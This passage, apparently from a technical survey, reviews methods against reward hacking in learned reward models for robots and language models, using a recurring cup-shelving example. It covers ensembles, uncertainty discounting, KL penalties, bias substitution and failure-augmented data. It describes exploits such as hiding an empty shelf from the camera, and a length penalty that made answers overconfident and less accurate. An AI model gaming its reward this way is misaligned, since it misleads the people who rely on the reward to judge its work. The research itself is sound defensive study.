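Suppose F contains the true reward and the faulty one from the earlier example, which gives 1 to the usual success and 1.01 to shelving the wrong cup. Always using the handle has a regret of 0.01 under the faulty reward and 0 under the true one. If the policy always shelves the wrong cup, its regret is 0 under the faulty reward and 1 under the true one. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret shelves the wrong cup only about 1% of the time.

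Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a training method called PAGAR. It considers every reward under which the expert's return is within a chosen limit of the best policy's. One policy learns the task, a second estimates the best achievable return, and PAGAR searches for the candidate reward that makes the gap between their returns largest. Zhou and Li report better results than standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations. Their guarantee depends on the limit. If it is too strict, it may exclude every reward that matches the task, and if it is too loose, there may be no policy that does well under all the candidates.

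Robust planning helps little when the demonstrations cover none of the available options. Suppose the cup's handle faces the wall, achieving nothing scores 0, and the rim grip and the wrong cup could each score anything from 0 to 1. A robot that chooses between the two at random has a worst-case regret of 0.5, and no policy can do better. Lazzati and Metelli call this number the *uninformativeness* of the feedback. When it is too high, they advise collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee. Here, a single label marking the wrong cup as a failure would reduce the uninformativeness to zero, because the rim grip would then score at least as high as any other option under every reward function still possible.

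Maximising the worst-case reward, as in the lava example, gives a different answer from minimising regret. If both unfamiliar outcomes might do harm and score below zero, the robot does nothing, because the worst-case reward doesn't count a missed success as a loss, as regret does.

### Ensembles and shared mistakes

A deep network can't list every reward that fits its data. Engineers often approximate the set with an *ensemble*, several reward models trained on the same task with different random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways to combine the scores R₁, …, R_k:

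lowest score = min(R₁, …, R_k)

penalised score = mean − λ × variance

Using the lowest score protects against over-estimation as long as at least one model doesn't over-estimate. The penalised score instead reduces the reward where the models disagree. Suppose λ is 5 and five models score the cup robot's outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
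| Usual success | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Unusual success | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Wrong cup | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Nothing achieved | 0.05 from all five | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With KL regularisation at β = 0.2, training on the mean score increases the share of rollouts with the wrong cup from 4% to 19%. The lowest score reduces it to 2%, and the penalised score leaves it at 4%. But the reward models also disagree about the rim grip, so its share falls from 1% to 0.3% with the lowest score and to 0.2% with the penalised score. The penalised score also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so engineers have to choose λ again for each new scale.

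Coste and colleagues worked with language models far smaller than today's. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people, and trained five reward models with 44 million parameters each. They used best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With flipped labels, the true score eventually fell as selection on the five models' mean score grew stronger, but it didn't fall with either cautious score. Ensembles improved the final true score over single reward models by about 75% with flipped labels and 30% without.

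In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it unless the researchers added a small KL penalty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used people's judgements for two of their three tasks, looked for specific exploits, and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models. These had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data but disagreed more about answers from an optimised policy. An ensemble therefore worked better when its members came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-N summarisation, the summaries it chose beat the initial policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single models. These figures may be too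 favourable, because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data.

Even the more varied ensembles failed when their members made the same mistake. In one task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so the comparisons gave no obvious reason to favour lists. After the policy was trained on the ensemble's reward, about half of its answers were lists. Three of the five members had the same effect when each was used alone. In another task, summaries doubled in length.

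The models share training data and a network design, so their errors aren't independent. If they were, and each of five models overrated a mistake with probability 10%, all five would do so only once in 100,000 cases. If all five scored the wrong cup 0.7, the lowest score would be 0.7 and the variance zero, and training on the lowest score would raise the share of rollouts with the wrong cup to 22%. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement is a good sign of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from the training data all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This would also explain why using the lowest of several predictions helped only briefly in Xu and Denil's walker task.

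Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores, so one model may score every answer to a question 3 points higher than another does. The lowest score then always comes from the second model. Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

Ensembles of large models also take extra memory and computing power. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore estimates uncertainty with a single reward model.

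### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by uncertainty instead of subtracting it. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value, which is the return it expects after taking that action. Three simulated annotators also rate the reward. The agent then chooses actions by

score = μ / (1 + λ(a × σ_model + b × σ_people))

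where μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ_model is their standard deviation and σ_people is the standard deviation of the three ratings. With Singha's settings, λ = 2 and a = b = ½, the denominator is 1 + σ_model + σ_people. An action with μ = 4 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 therefore scores 4/2.5, or 1.6.

Unlike subtraction, division can't turn a positive value negative, but it wrongly raises the score of an action whose value is already negative. If μ is −4, the same uncertainty raises the score to −1.6, so an uncertain bad action scores higher than an equally bad certain one. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes that μ is positive.

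In the main experiment, an agent crosses a six-by-six grid to reach a goal that gives a reward of 10. Each step subtracts 0.1, and a trap square gives an observed reward of 4 but a penalty under the true reward. The table shows averages over ten runs, with ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm, for comparison.

| Method | Trap visits per episode | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
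| Q-learning | 16.2 | 57.8 | −19.8 |
| Uncertainty discounting | about 0 | 9.1 | −4.0 |

The agent clearly learned to avoid the trap, but it is less clear that it learned the task. Its true return was −4.0, the same as an agent would get by wandering for the full 40 steps without touching the trap or the goal. Singha reports that the agent learned to reach the goal late in training, which fits the observed return of 9.1 but not the true return. The paper gives the gap between the two returns as 3.2, but its figures imply 13.1.

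The headline result, a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking, comes from a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, where visits to the traps fell from about 4,290 to 274. Elsewhere, the paper gives counts of 141 and 10 for the same grid size, traps and training period. Both pairs show a reduction of more than 90%, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the counts.

The simulated annotators also make the problem easier. One of them gives ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement between annotators reveals where the traps are. Real annotators might all agree on a bad rating. The version that uses only disagreement between the five value estimates is a fairer test, and it reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4. Measuring both kinds of uncertainty without discounting left 13.5 visits, so the benefit came from acting on the uncertainty.

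### What a KL penalty can't distinguish

The KL penalty subtracts β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) from the reward of each rollout x, whether or not that reward is uncertain. It discourages behaviour that the initial policy rarely produces, but because it depends only on probabilities, it restrains an unusual success as much as an equally rare exploit. Suppose the cup's handle faces the wall and the initial policy grips the rim in 1% of rollouts. With a perfect reward of 1 for the rim grip and 0 for everything else, training at β = 0.2 raises that grip to 60%. If the reward model instead gives 1 to an exploit that also starts at 1%, such as holding the cup in front of the camera to hide the empty shelf, the exploit rises to 60% too. A larger β would make both behaviours less common, and a smaller β would make both more common.

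Coste and colleagues found that, with single reward models and flipped labels, preventing reward hacking with the KL penalty alone took a coefficient of 0.2 and noticeably reduced the final true score. With either cautious ensemble score, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced it. This supports Eisenstein and colleagues' argument that a KL penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors and that a policy should move away from its starting point where the reward is reliable.

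### Pressure moving to another flaw

Engineers who know about a particular flaw can also subtract a penalty for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that training may then exploit a different flaw. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the reward

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

because reward models often favour long answers. (A token is a word or part of a word.) They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

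| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened the answers as intended, but they also became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a test of that kind would not have revealed either problem. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which reward models tend to treat as a lack of confidence. But shorter answers also leave less room to work through a problem, so greater confidence may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

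The researchers also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the testers know every answer's true reward. They construct four initial policies for which all such tests give identical results, although training on the repaired reward ends differently for each. They advise optimising a policy on the repaired reward and measuring other features of its behaviour, such as confidence and sycophancy, though this can't detect a shift to a feature that nobody measures.

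Uncertainty penalties may redirect optimisation in the same way. They lower the scores of exploits on which the reward models in an ensemble disagree, so the highest-scoring exploits that remain are those on which all the models agree.

### Optimism and caution

An agent needs some reward for unfamiliar behaviour if it has to discover how to succeed, but should get little if it has to avoid exploiting errors in the reward model. Rewarding such behaviour makes sense when the agent can't yet do the task well, a failed attempt does little harm, and somebody will correct the score afterwards. Caution is better when the agent already has an acceptable way to act, even if that is to stop, and a mistake would do serious harm or go uncorrected.

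A calculation shows how much depends on correction. In the initial policy's rollouts, the wrong cup is four times as common as the rim grip, so suppose an unfamiliar way of shelving a cup has a 20% chance of being right. A success is worth 1, a failure costs 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. A single attempt is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. If a person then labels the result, the robot can repeat a success 100 times and abandon a failure, so the whole plan is worth

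−0.6 + 0.2 × 100 = 19.4

If nobody labels the result and the robot makes 101 attempts anyway, the attempts are worth −60.6. The behaviour and its chance of success are the same whether or not someone labels the result, so no fixed reward for unfamiliarity can suit both cases. Whether the robot should try also depends on how bad a failure is. If a failure is worth −50 because it breaks something, the labelled plan is worth 0.2 × 101 − 0.8 × 50 = −19.8, and the robot shouldn't make even one attempt without a simulator or a person ready to stop it.

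When failures during training do little harm, engineers can let the robot explore under supervision and make it cautious after deployment. An ensemble gives each behaviour a mean score and a standard deviation. During exploration, the robot could act on the mean plus the standard deviation while a person labels the results. After deployment, it could act on the mean minus the standard deviation. With the five scores above, the exploration scores are 0.68 for the rim grip and 0.96 for the wrong cup, so the robot has reason to try both. The cautious scores are 0.12 and 0.44, which still rank the wrong cup higher. The labels correct this ranking, while caution only limits the damage in situations that nobody has labelled.

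However much a robot explores under supervision, it may still meet something new, such as lava, once it is in use. A cautious robot can then fall back on familiar behaviour or ask for help. Singha suggests that the agent defer the decision when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and warns that too strong a penalty early in training may suppress exploration the agent needs.

Both phases depend on the models in the ensemble disagreeing about behaviour they were not trained on. If all five models give the wrong cup a score of 0.7, the standard deviation is zero, so the wrong cup earns no bonus during exploration and no penalty after deployment. A person who reviews only cases where the models disagree would never see this error. Some of the labels should therefore go to the highest-scoring behaviour, even where the models agree.

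## Using related tasks and distance to the demonstrations

Caution limits the damage from a wrong score, but a robot needs more information than ten demonstrations contain to learn whether the rim grip is acceptable. An engineer with ten demonstrations of shelving the red cup may also have hundreds of recordings of the same robot doing similar jobs, such as shelving a blue cup or putting the red one in the sink. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, call this setting *few-shot inverse reinforcement learning with multi-task demonstrations*. The agent has a few demonstrations of the new task and many of related tasks, but it can practise only the new one. For example, a company may have recordings of cleaning robots in many homes but no way to rebuild those homes for training.

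The MPG method sums two rewards, one from a discriminator that learns from all the tasks and one from an estimate of how far the agent is from the demonstrations.

### A discriminator that also sees a demonstration

An ordinary discriminator receives only a state and an action. MPG's discriminator also receives a demonstration τ and estimates the probability d(τ, s, a) that the state-action pair came from an expert at the task in τ. It trains on three kinds of pair, shown here for the cup robot.

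| Demonstration | State and action | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Shelving the red cup | From an expert shelving the red cup | Expert |
| Shelving the red cup | From an expert shelving the blue cup | Not expert |
| Any task | From the agent's own rollouts | Not expert |

The mismatched pairs in the middle row could correct the error with the wrong cup. The earlier five-feature classifier had no reason to give colour extra weight. Here, two experts make almost the same movements with different cups, so the network can get the labels right only by comparing the cup's colour with the one in the demonstration. (The printed loss doesn't quite match these labels. Minimising it gives the right labels but has no lower limit, and maximising it reverses them. The text describes ordinary binary classification.)

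The related tasks don't improve the ideal discriminator. If all three kinds of pair have equal weight, the calculation used for adversarial imitation now gives

d(x) = p_expert(x) / (p_expert(x) + p_other(x) + p_agent(x))

where p_other is the probability that experts at the other tasks produce x. This is never higher than the ordinary discriminator's value. It is lower for movements that tasks share, such as lifting the red cup, which is expert behaviour on the way to the shelf and on the way to the sink. Any benefit must therefore come from better generalisation, since a network with hundreds of related demonstrations can learn which features distinguish one task from another.

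### Distance in steps

The discriminator may still give almost nothing to behaviour away from the demonstrations, as in ordinary adversarial imitation. MPG therefore learns a *proximity function* p(s), which, despite its name, is a distance. It estimates the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from state s back to a demonstrated state. Training makes p as large as possible on the agent's states, subject to two constraints:

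p(s) ≤ p(s′) + ζ for every move from s to s′ in the agent's rollouts

p(s) = 0 for every demonstrated state

The first is a triangle constraint. If one step takes the agent from s to s′, then s can be at most ζ further from the demonstrations than s′, where ζ is the distance assigned to a step. Liu and Zhang compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. In practice, they replace the constraints with penalties and keep p between 0 and 1.

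The combined reward is

R = d(s, a) + λ(p(s) − p(s′))

With their settings, λ = 100 and ζ = 0.001, each step towards the demonstrations is worth 0.1.

Suppose five states lie in a row. The expert visited only E, the agent has moved along the row in both directions, and the discriminator gives 0.9 to the expert's action in E and nothing elsewhere. The constraint limits p to 0.001 in A, one step from E, to 0.002 in B, and so on. Training pushes each value up to its limit.

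| | E | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance p | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Discriminator's reward | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proximity reward for a step towards E | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the discriminator alone, an agent in D receives zero whether it stays or moves to C, so it can find E only by chance. The proximity reward gives it 0.1 for each step back and subtracts 0.1 for each step further out, so going from C to D and back earns nothing overall.

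This guidance works only if the agent has returned to E at least once. If no rollout contains the move from A to E, the four distances can all rise to the maximum of 1, which would make the proximity reward flat too.

Because there are few demonstrated states, MPG also treats an agent's state as demonstrated when d exceeds a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the task. This covers more states, but it also lets the discriminator's mistakes affect the proximity reward. If MPG's discriminator mistook the wrong cup for a success, as the five-feature classifier did, the wrong cup would get a distance of zero, and the proximity reward would guide the robot towards it.

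### Results on nine tasks

Liu and Zhang tested MPG in simulation on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven tasks for a robot arm. The starting positions varied, and in the arm tasks the table's position and the distracting objects around the target also varied. The networks received positions rather than camera images. The maze and the stacking task each had three related tasks, and the arm tasks had ten. Each related task had 200 demonstrations.

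The table shows success rates in percent for MPG and the best of nine baselines on each task, with 95% intervals over five runs. *Behavioural cloning* copies the expert's actions by supervised learning, without a reward. The "conditioned" version also receives a demonstration and learns from the related tasks.

| Task | Demonstrations | MPG | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 94.1 ± 3.6 | 96.0 ± 2.8 (goal proximity) |
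| Stack a block | 25 | 61.6 ± 19.9 | 25.9 ± 43.9 (GAIL) |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 94.1 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 23.0 (Transformer cloning) |
| Lock a door | 10 | 57.6 ± 31.8 | 52.0 ± 16.7 (conditioned cloning) |
| Unlock a door | 5 | 78.6 ± 22.0 | 61.4 ± 20.1 (conditioned cloning) |
| Slide a plate back | 5 | 63.9 ± 23.7 | 35.5 ± 21.4 (GAIL) |
| Open a door | 2 | 97.0 ± 1.1 | 50.2 ± 34.1 (GAIL) |
| Pull a lever | 25 | 93.2 ± 3.0 | 52.2 ± 45.1 (GAIL) |
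| Press a button past a wall | 10 | 90.5 ± 5.8 | 69.0 ± 25.6 (conditioned cloning) |

MPG averaged 81.2%, 24.7 points above the best baseline for each task. That is a demanding comparison because no single baseline did that well across all the tasks, and the best overall, conditioned cloning, averaged 40.7%. But the intervals are wide, and the result for locking a door is practically a tie.

One baseline, DVD, trains its discriminator only on matched and mismatched pairs of demonstrations, then freezes it. DVD averaged 14.6%, which Liu and Zhang attribute to policies exploiting the frozen reward. Training on mismatched pairs therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a reward safe to optimise.

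In further tests, each half of MPG's reward did worse alone than the two did together. The discriminator contributed little without the related tasks, since MPG then did about as well as the proximity reward alone in most of the tasks tested. Adding the proximity reward to GAIL helped in three of five tasks, but the arm tasks needed 200 demonstrations for a consistent gain. Block stacking improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, but not from four to eight.

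MPG's reward changes with the policy, and Liu and Zhang acknowledge that the reward can't train a new policy from scratch. It would therefore fail the relearning test. Success rates also don't show how the reward scores a correct but unusual rollout.

### Correct routes away from the demonstrations

A reward for staying close to the demonstrations may penalise every other way of doing the task, depending on how it measures closeness. The simplest version, which *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) defines, is minus the distance from the agent's state to the nearest demonstrated state, measured for example as a straight line. This reward penalises every moment of an unusual route, but it may barely penalise putting the wrong cup on the shelf, because that cup looks so much like the right one.

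Counting steps avoids some of this. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) rewards states from which the agent can probably reach a demonstrated state in one step, or in several. In MPG, the proximity rewards of a whole rollout add up, before discounting, to

λ(p(first state) − p(last state))

A robot that leaves the demonstrated states and then returns to them receives no net penalty. If it grips the red cup at the rim but puts it on the shelf as usual, it ends in a state like the last one in the demonstrations. If it shelves the wrong cup, it should be penalised, because it would have to take that cup down and shelve the red one to return to the demonstrated states. This works only if the network recognises the final state in each case, and a network trained on few demonstrations may memorise them instead.

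A different proximity reward does discourage new routes. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier method, the "goal proximity" baseline in the table, which estimates progress towards the goal. A demonstrated state k steps before the goal gets the value δᵏ, where δ is slightly below 1, while training pushes the value of the agent's own states towards zero. The reward for a step is the increase in value. In the paper's example, the expert can move only horizontally and vertically, so it follows two edges of a grid to the opposite corner. The agent can also take a diagonal shortcut, but the cells along it have low values because the expert never visited them.

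Suppose the grid is five cells wide, δ is 0.95 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The expert needs eight moves and the diagonal shortcut takes four. The starting cell has a value of 0.95⁸, or 0.66, so the shortcut's first move has a reward of −0.66. The next two moves have a reward of 0 and the last has a reward of 1. Although the shortcut is twice as fast, its discounted return is 0.307, compared with 0.324 for the expert's route. Its only positive reward comes on the last move, so an agent that turns back earlier gains nothing from trying it.

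Li and colleagues fix this by interpolating values. They run the value network several times with random parts switched off, and treat its estimate for a state as reliable if the results vary no more than they do on demonstrated states. When an agent's path connects two reliable states, the states between them get values that rise smoothly from the first state's value to the second's. The diagonal's values become 0.66, 0.74, 0.81, 0.90 and 1, and its return rises to 0.331, slightly above the expert's.

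Only this method found the shortcut in their grid experiment. They also trained a policy for a real robot arm from demonstrations that a person had recorded using a joystick that controlled one axis at a time. The robot finished the task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for behavioural cloning, which copied the slow movements. Interpolation would also give credit to a rim grip that ends in a familiar state. But if the network confidently classifies the wrong cup on the shelf as success, every step towards that cup also receives credit.

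MPG would probably still prefer the expert's route on this grid. The diagonal loses 0.1 on each of its first two moves and gains 0.1 on each of its last two, so the proximity reward favours neither route. But if the discriminator gives 0.5 for each demonstrated move, the expert's route earns 4 along the edges, while the diagonal may earn almost nothing.

### Learning from tasks with known rewards

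Demonstrations of related tasks show what experts do, but not what the true reward would be for anything else. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, assume that for many related tasks, the true reward is known. Each training task supplies a set of recorded behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their rewards. One network summarises the behaviour, and another predicts the reward of a state from that summary. Training minimises

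(predicted reward − true reward)²

averaged over tasks and states. For a new task, the networks need only the behaviour.

The labelled states can include ones that no expert produced, such as rim grips and wrong cups, so the model can learn how each should score. The paper proves that with unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model and labelled states from the whole state space, the prediction approaches the average true reward among tasks that fit the demonstrated behaviour. For example, if 80% of the training tasks that fit a handle-grip demonstration give rim grips a reward of 1, and the rest give them 0, the rim grip scores 0.8. The proof assumes that the new task and its demonstrator come from the same distribution as the training data.

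Schwarzer and colleagues learned rewards from gestures in a simulated pick-and-place task. In the recordings, the arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the initial distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Standard imitation methods made no progress. The reward model therefore rewarded behaviour absent from the recordings. However, the tasks differed only in where the goal was, so the gesture had to indicate only a position.

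The method needs a lot of data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled states. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, pick-and-place policies covered only 2% of the distance, though policies for a simpler reaching task covered 50%. The learned reward was sometimes hackable when the labelled states did not cover regions that the policy later explored.

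### Splitting demonstrations into subtasks

Another way to add information is to label the stages of each demonstration. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) proposes REDS, which treats the number of the current subtask as the true reward. For the cup robot, reaching for the cup might be 0, carrying it 1 and releasing it on the shelf 2. The reward model learns to match these numbers from video and to score later frames of a demonstration higher than earlier ones. During reinforcement learning, REDS identifies the current subtask by comparing the latest images with a written instruction for each subtask and choosing the best match, so nobody has to label the stages.

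REDS used 50 labelled demonstrations for each simulated task and 300 for a real furniture-assembly task, along with rollouts from partly trained agents. After 150 practice episodes on the furniture task, the robot completed 2.45 subtasks on average, up from 1.10, while the two rival rewards produced almost no improvement. Given only new instructions, a model trained on opening a door and on opening and closing a drawer could also train agents to close a door and a window, tasks that recombine familiar objects and movements.

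The labels can help an unusual success be rewarded if they mark what the robot has achieved. But REDS labels the agent's rollouts automatically, by measuring their similarity to each subtask's instruction. If the similarity falls below a minimum calculated from the demonstrations, REDS marks the subtask as failed and assigns the rest of the rollout to it. If a rim grip looks too unlike the demonstrated grips, REDS could label the robot as stuck at the first subtask even when it puts the red cup on the shelf. Kim and colleagues also warn that subtasks with similar videos and instructions may receive inappropriate rewards, as might happen with "lift the red cup" and "lift the blue cup".

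| Method | Data for the new task | Extra data |
|---|---|---|
| MPG | 2 to 25 demonstrations and the agent's rollouts | 200 demonstrations of each of 3 to 10 related tasks |
| Supervised reward inference | Recorded behaviour, possibly only gestures | Behaviour and reward-labelled states from up to 1,280 tasks |
| REDS | 50 to 300 demonstrations and the agent's rollouts | Subtask labels and a written instruction for each subtask |

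General-purpose reward models for robots, such as Robometer, extend the use of related tasks to large collections of robot videos.

### What the related tasks leave out

All these ways of transferring a reward assume that what marks good behaviour in the related tasks also marks it in the new one. Liu and Zhang's stacking experiment suits this assumption. The new task was to put the purple block on the blue one, and the related tasks included putting purple on green and black on blue, so the discriminator could learn from mismatched pairs to check the colour of each block. If every related task had only one cup on the table, the discriminator wouldn't learn to check the cup's colour. The arm experiments are a harder test, because Liu and Zhang drew the related tasks at random from a list that excluded the tasks being tested. MPG still did well in them.

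Demonstrations of related tasks can also supply a behaviour that is missing by chance. Ten demonstrations will probably miss a grip that experts use 2% of the time. If experts at three related tasks use it equally often, the chance that 600 independent demonstrations all miss it is about 1 in 180,000. But the related demonstrations in the arm experiments came from hand-written programs, which tend to repeat one technique. If such a program never grips the rim, 600 demonstrations will contain no rim grips, and they will give the discriminator more evidence than ten would that experts use the handle.

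Even a related task that contains rim grips can mislead the discriminator. Suppose experts grip the red cup by the rim only when they put it in the sink. A rim grip is then labelled as expert behaviour when paired with a sink demonstration and as non-expert behaviour when paired with a shelf demonstration. The discriminator may learn to treat rim grips as a sign of the sink task. Training encourages it to ignore the grip only if rim grips occur across many tasks, including the new one.

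If no related task contains the rim grip, the discriminator's score for it again depends on the network's built-in assumptions until the agent tries the grip, and training then labels it as non-expert. MPG's distance can still give the robot credit, because the distance depends on where the grip leads, but only if the result resembles the end of a demonstration. If the robot leaves the red cup upside down on the shelf and no demonstration ends that way, the distance stays high even if the person who wanted the cup shelved would be satisfied.

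## Adding failures and asking for judgements

A person who saw the red cup upside down on the shelf could say at once whether it counts as shelved. Demonstrations don't supply that judgement, even when they come from hundreds of related tasks, because nearly all of them show an expert succeeding.

Successes can show how often a reward model rejects good behaviour. They can't show how often it accepts bad behaviour, because that rate is a share of failures:

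false-positive rate = failures the model accepts / all failures

A reward model that accepts everything makes no mistakes on demonstrations, so demonstrations alone can't show how often a model accepts bad behaviour. Positive-unlabeled learning can estimate this rate from unlabeled rollouts, but only if somebody supplies the class prior, which is the fraction of rollouts that are good.

Labelled failures let us measure a model's false-positive rate directly. If the model rejects all of 100 randomly chosen failures, its false-positive rate is probably below 3%. The test gives much less information about a rare kind of failure. In the cup example, only about four of the 100 failures would involve the wrong cup, and a model that accepts half of all wrong cups would still have a 6% chance of rejecting all four.

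### Robot reward models and human rankings

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robot reward models are too generous because they have learned from too few failures. They tested three models on rollouts from RoboArena, where human evaluators run competing policies on real robots, with the same task and similar starting positions, and score each rollout from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues summed each reward model's frame scores for each rollout, then measured accuracy as how often these totals ranked two rollouts in the same order as the evaluator did. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

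One model came from *ReWiND* (2025), which trains a network on successful videos and on artificial failures made from them. The second, GVL, prompts a general vision-language model (here GPT-5) to reason about the frames and estimate progress. The third, Dopamine, is a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress.

The three models had accuracies of 0.72 to 0.77 on picking and placing objects. Accuracy fell to the low or mid 0.60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for using tools. In a separate video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores. GVL and ReWiND also gave rising scores to a robot that was spilling nuts beside a plate.

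The videos are direct evidence of over-estimation. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, because a model that scored every rollout too low could also rank them wrongly. Adding up the scores of each frame may introduce further errors. For example, if a near miss scores 0.4 in its first frame and 0.8 in the other nine, while a slow success climbs evenly from 0.1 to 1 over ten frames, the near miss totals 7.6 and the success only 5.5, even though the model scored both endings sensibly.

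Tian and colleagues then gave GVL examples of failure in its prompt, without retraining it. They tried three levels of detail:

| Added to the prompt | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of typical failures | Little or none |
| Descriptions and videos of real failures | About 8% better at picking, placing, pushing and pulling |
| Descriptions, videos and a score for each time step | About 10% better at pouring and using tools |

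The descriptions summarised the evaluators' comments, for example that the robot grasped the right object but didn't let go. Videos helped most where failures were easy to see, as when the robot took the wrong object. The scores helped with subtler mistakes. In one rollout the robot dropped a wiper, and GVL lowered its reward sharply at that moment only when its prompt included a scored failure.

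GVL generated those scores itself. The researchers ran it ten times on a pair of rollouts that an evaluator had compared, kept scores whose totals agreed with the evaluator's choice, and used the worse rollout's scores as the example. This filter is weak because even if GVL picked the better rollout only half the time, at least one of ten attempts would almost certainly agree with the evaluator, and its scores might still put the penalty in the wrong place. The examples also came from the tasks under test, so the gains don't show that examples of failure at one task help with another. A gain of ten percentage points would raise the best accuracy on tool use to only 0.72. The tests used a general model from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

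### Are more failures the answer?

Tian and colleagues argue that web data are a poor substitute for robot failures that people have judged, even if general vision-language models have already learned from the many accidents in those data. Their own experiment supports this, since GVL gained little from a written description of a failure but more from a video of one.

Another objection is that the sensors are at fault, because cameras don't record force, touch or sound. Tian and colleagues answer that people could judge the same rollouts without those signals. This answer is convincing when a lid visibly hits a bowl, but not when a grip is about to slip. *Robometer* acknowledges that its model can miss failures caused by contact forces or an unstable grasp until they become visible.

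Engineers might measure the reward model's uncertainty instead of collecting dangerous failures. Tian and colleagues respond that it is extremely hard to calibrate how often a model accepts failures when the data contain only successes. The ensembles whose members all made the same mistake illustrate this problem.

The last alternative is to replace learned rewards with rules that a program can check. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time, can express a rule such as "the lid reaches the table and never touches the bowl". Tian and colleagues say such rules have been hard to extend to the open world, though they may work well alongside learned rewards. Writing a rule requires no recorded failures, but the rule covers only the failures its author thought of.

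Real failures are hard to collect, because a robot has to carry out every attempt and may break something. Many public datasets also lack them, since engineers collect demonstrations mainly for policies to imitate. Several methods therefore generate failures from successful demonstrations.

### Rewinding, relabelling and cutting

*ReWiND* plays part of a successful video backwards. If a video shows a robot reaching for a cup and grasping it, then runs in reverse for a few frames, the robot seems to drop the cup. Robometer's training also uses rewound videos. Each frame's target is the fraction of the demonstration completed by that frame, so in an eight-frame video the targets rise from 1/8 to 1. A rewound version might show frames 1 to 6 and then 5, 4 and 3. Its targets would rise to 6/8 and fall back to 3/8, so a model couldn't fit them by counting frames.

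Relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) starts with a successful video, such as a robot putting a pepper in a pot. A vision-language model describes the video, and a language model proposes instructions that the robot's actions fulfil only partly or not at all. "Clean the pot" counts as no success, while "place the pepper on the shelf" counts as partial success because the robot did move the pepper. A final check discards examples whose score doesn't fit the video.

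They also cut successful videos short at an early, middle or late point and keep the original instruction, so the robot appears to stop before finishing. Every example receives a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success).

For the cup robot, a video of shelving a blue cup, relabelled "shelve the red cup", would serve the same purpose as MPG's mismatched pairs. But partial credit could bring the problem back. If shelving the wrong cup scores 3 out of 5 (0.5 after rescaling), while both kinds of success score 1 and achieving nothing scores 0, KL-regularised optimisation at β = 0.5 would raise the wrong cup's share of rollouts from 4% to 7.5%.

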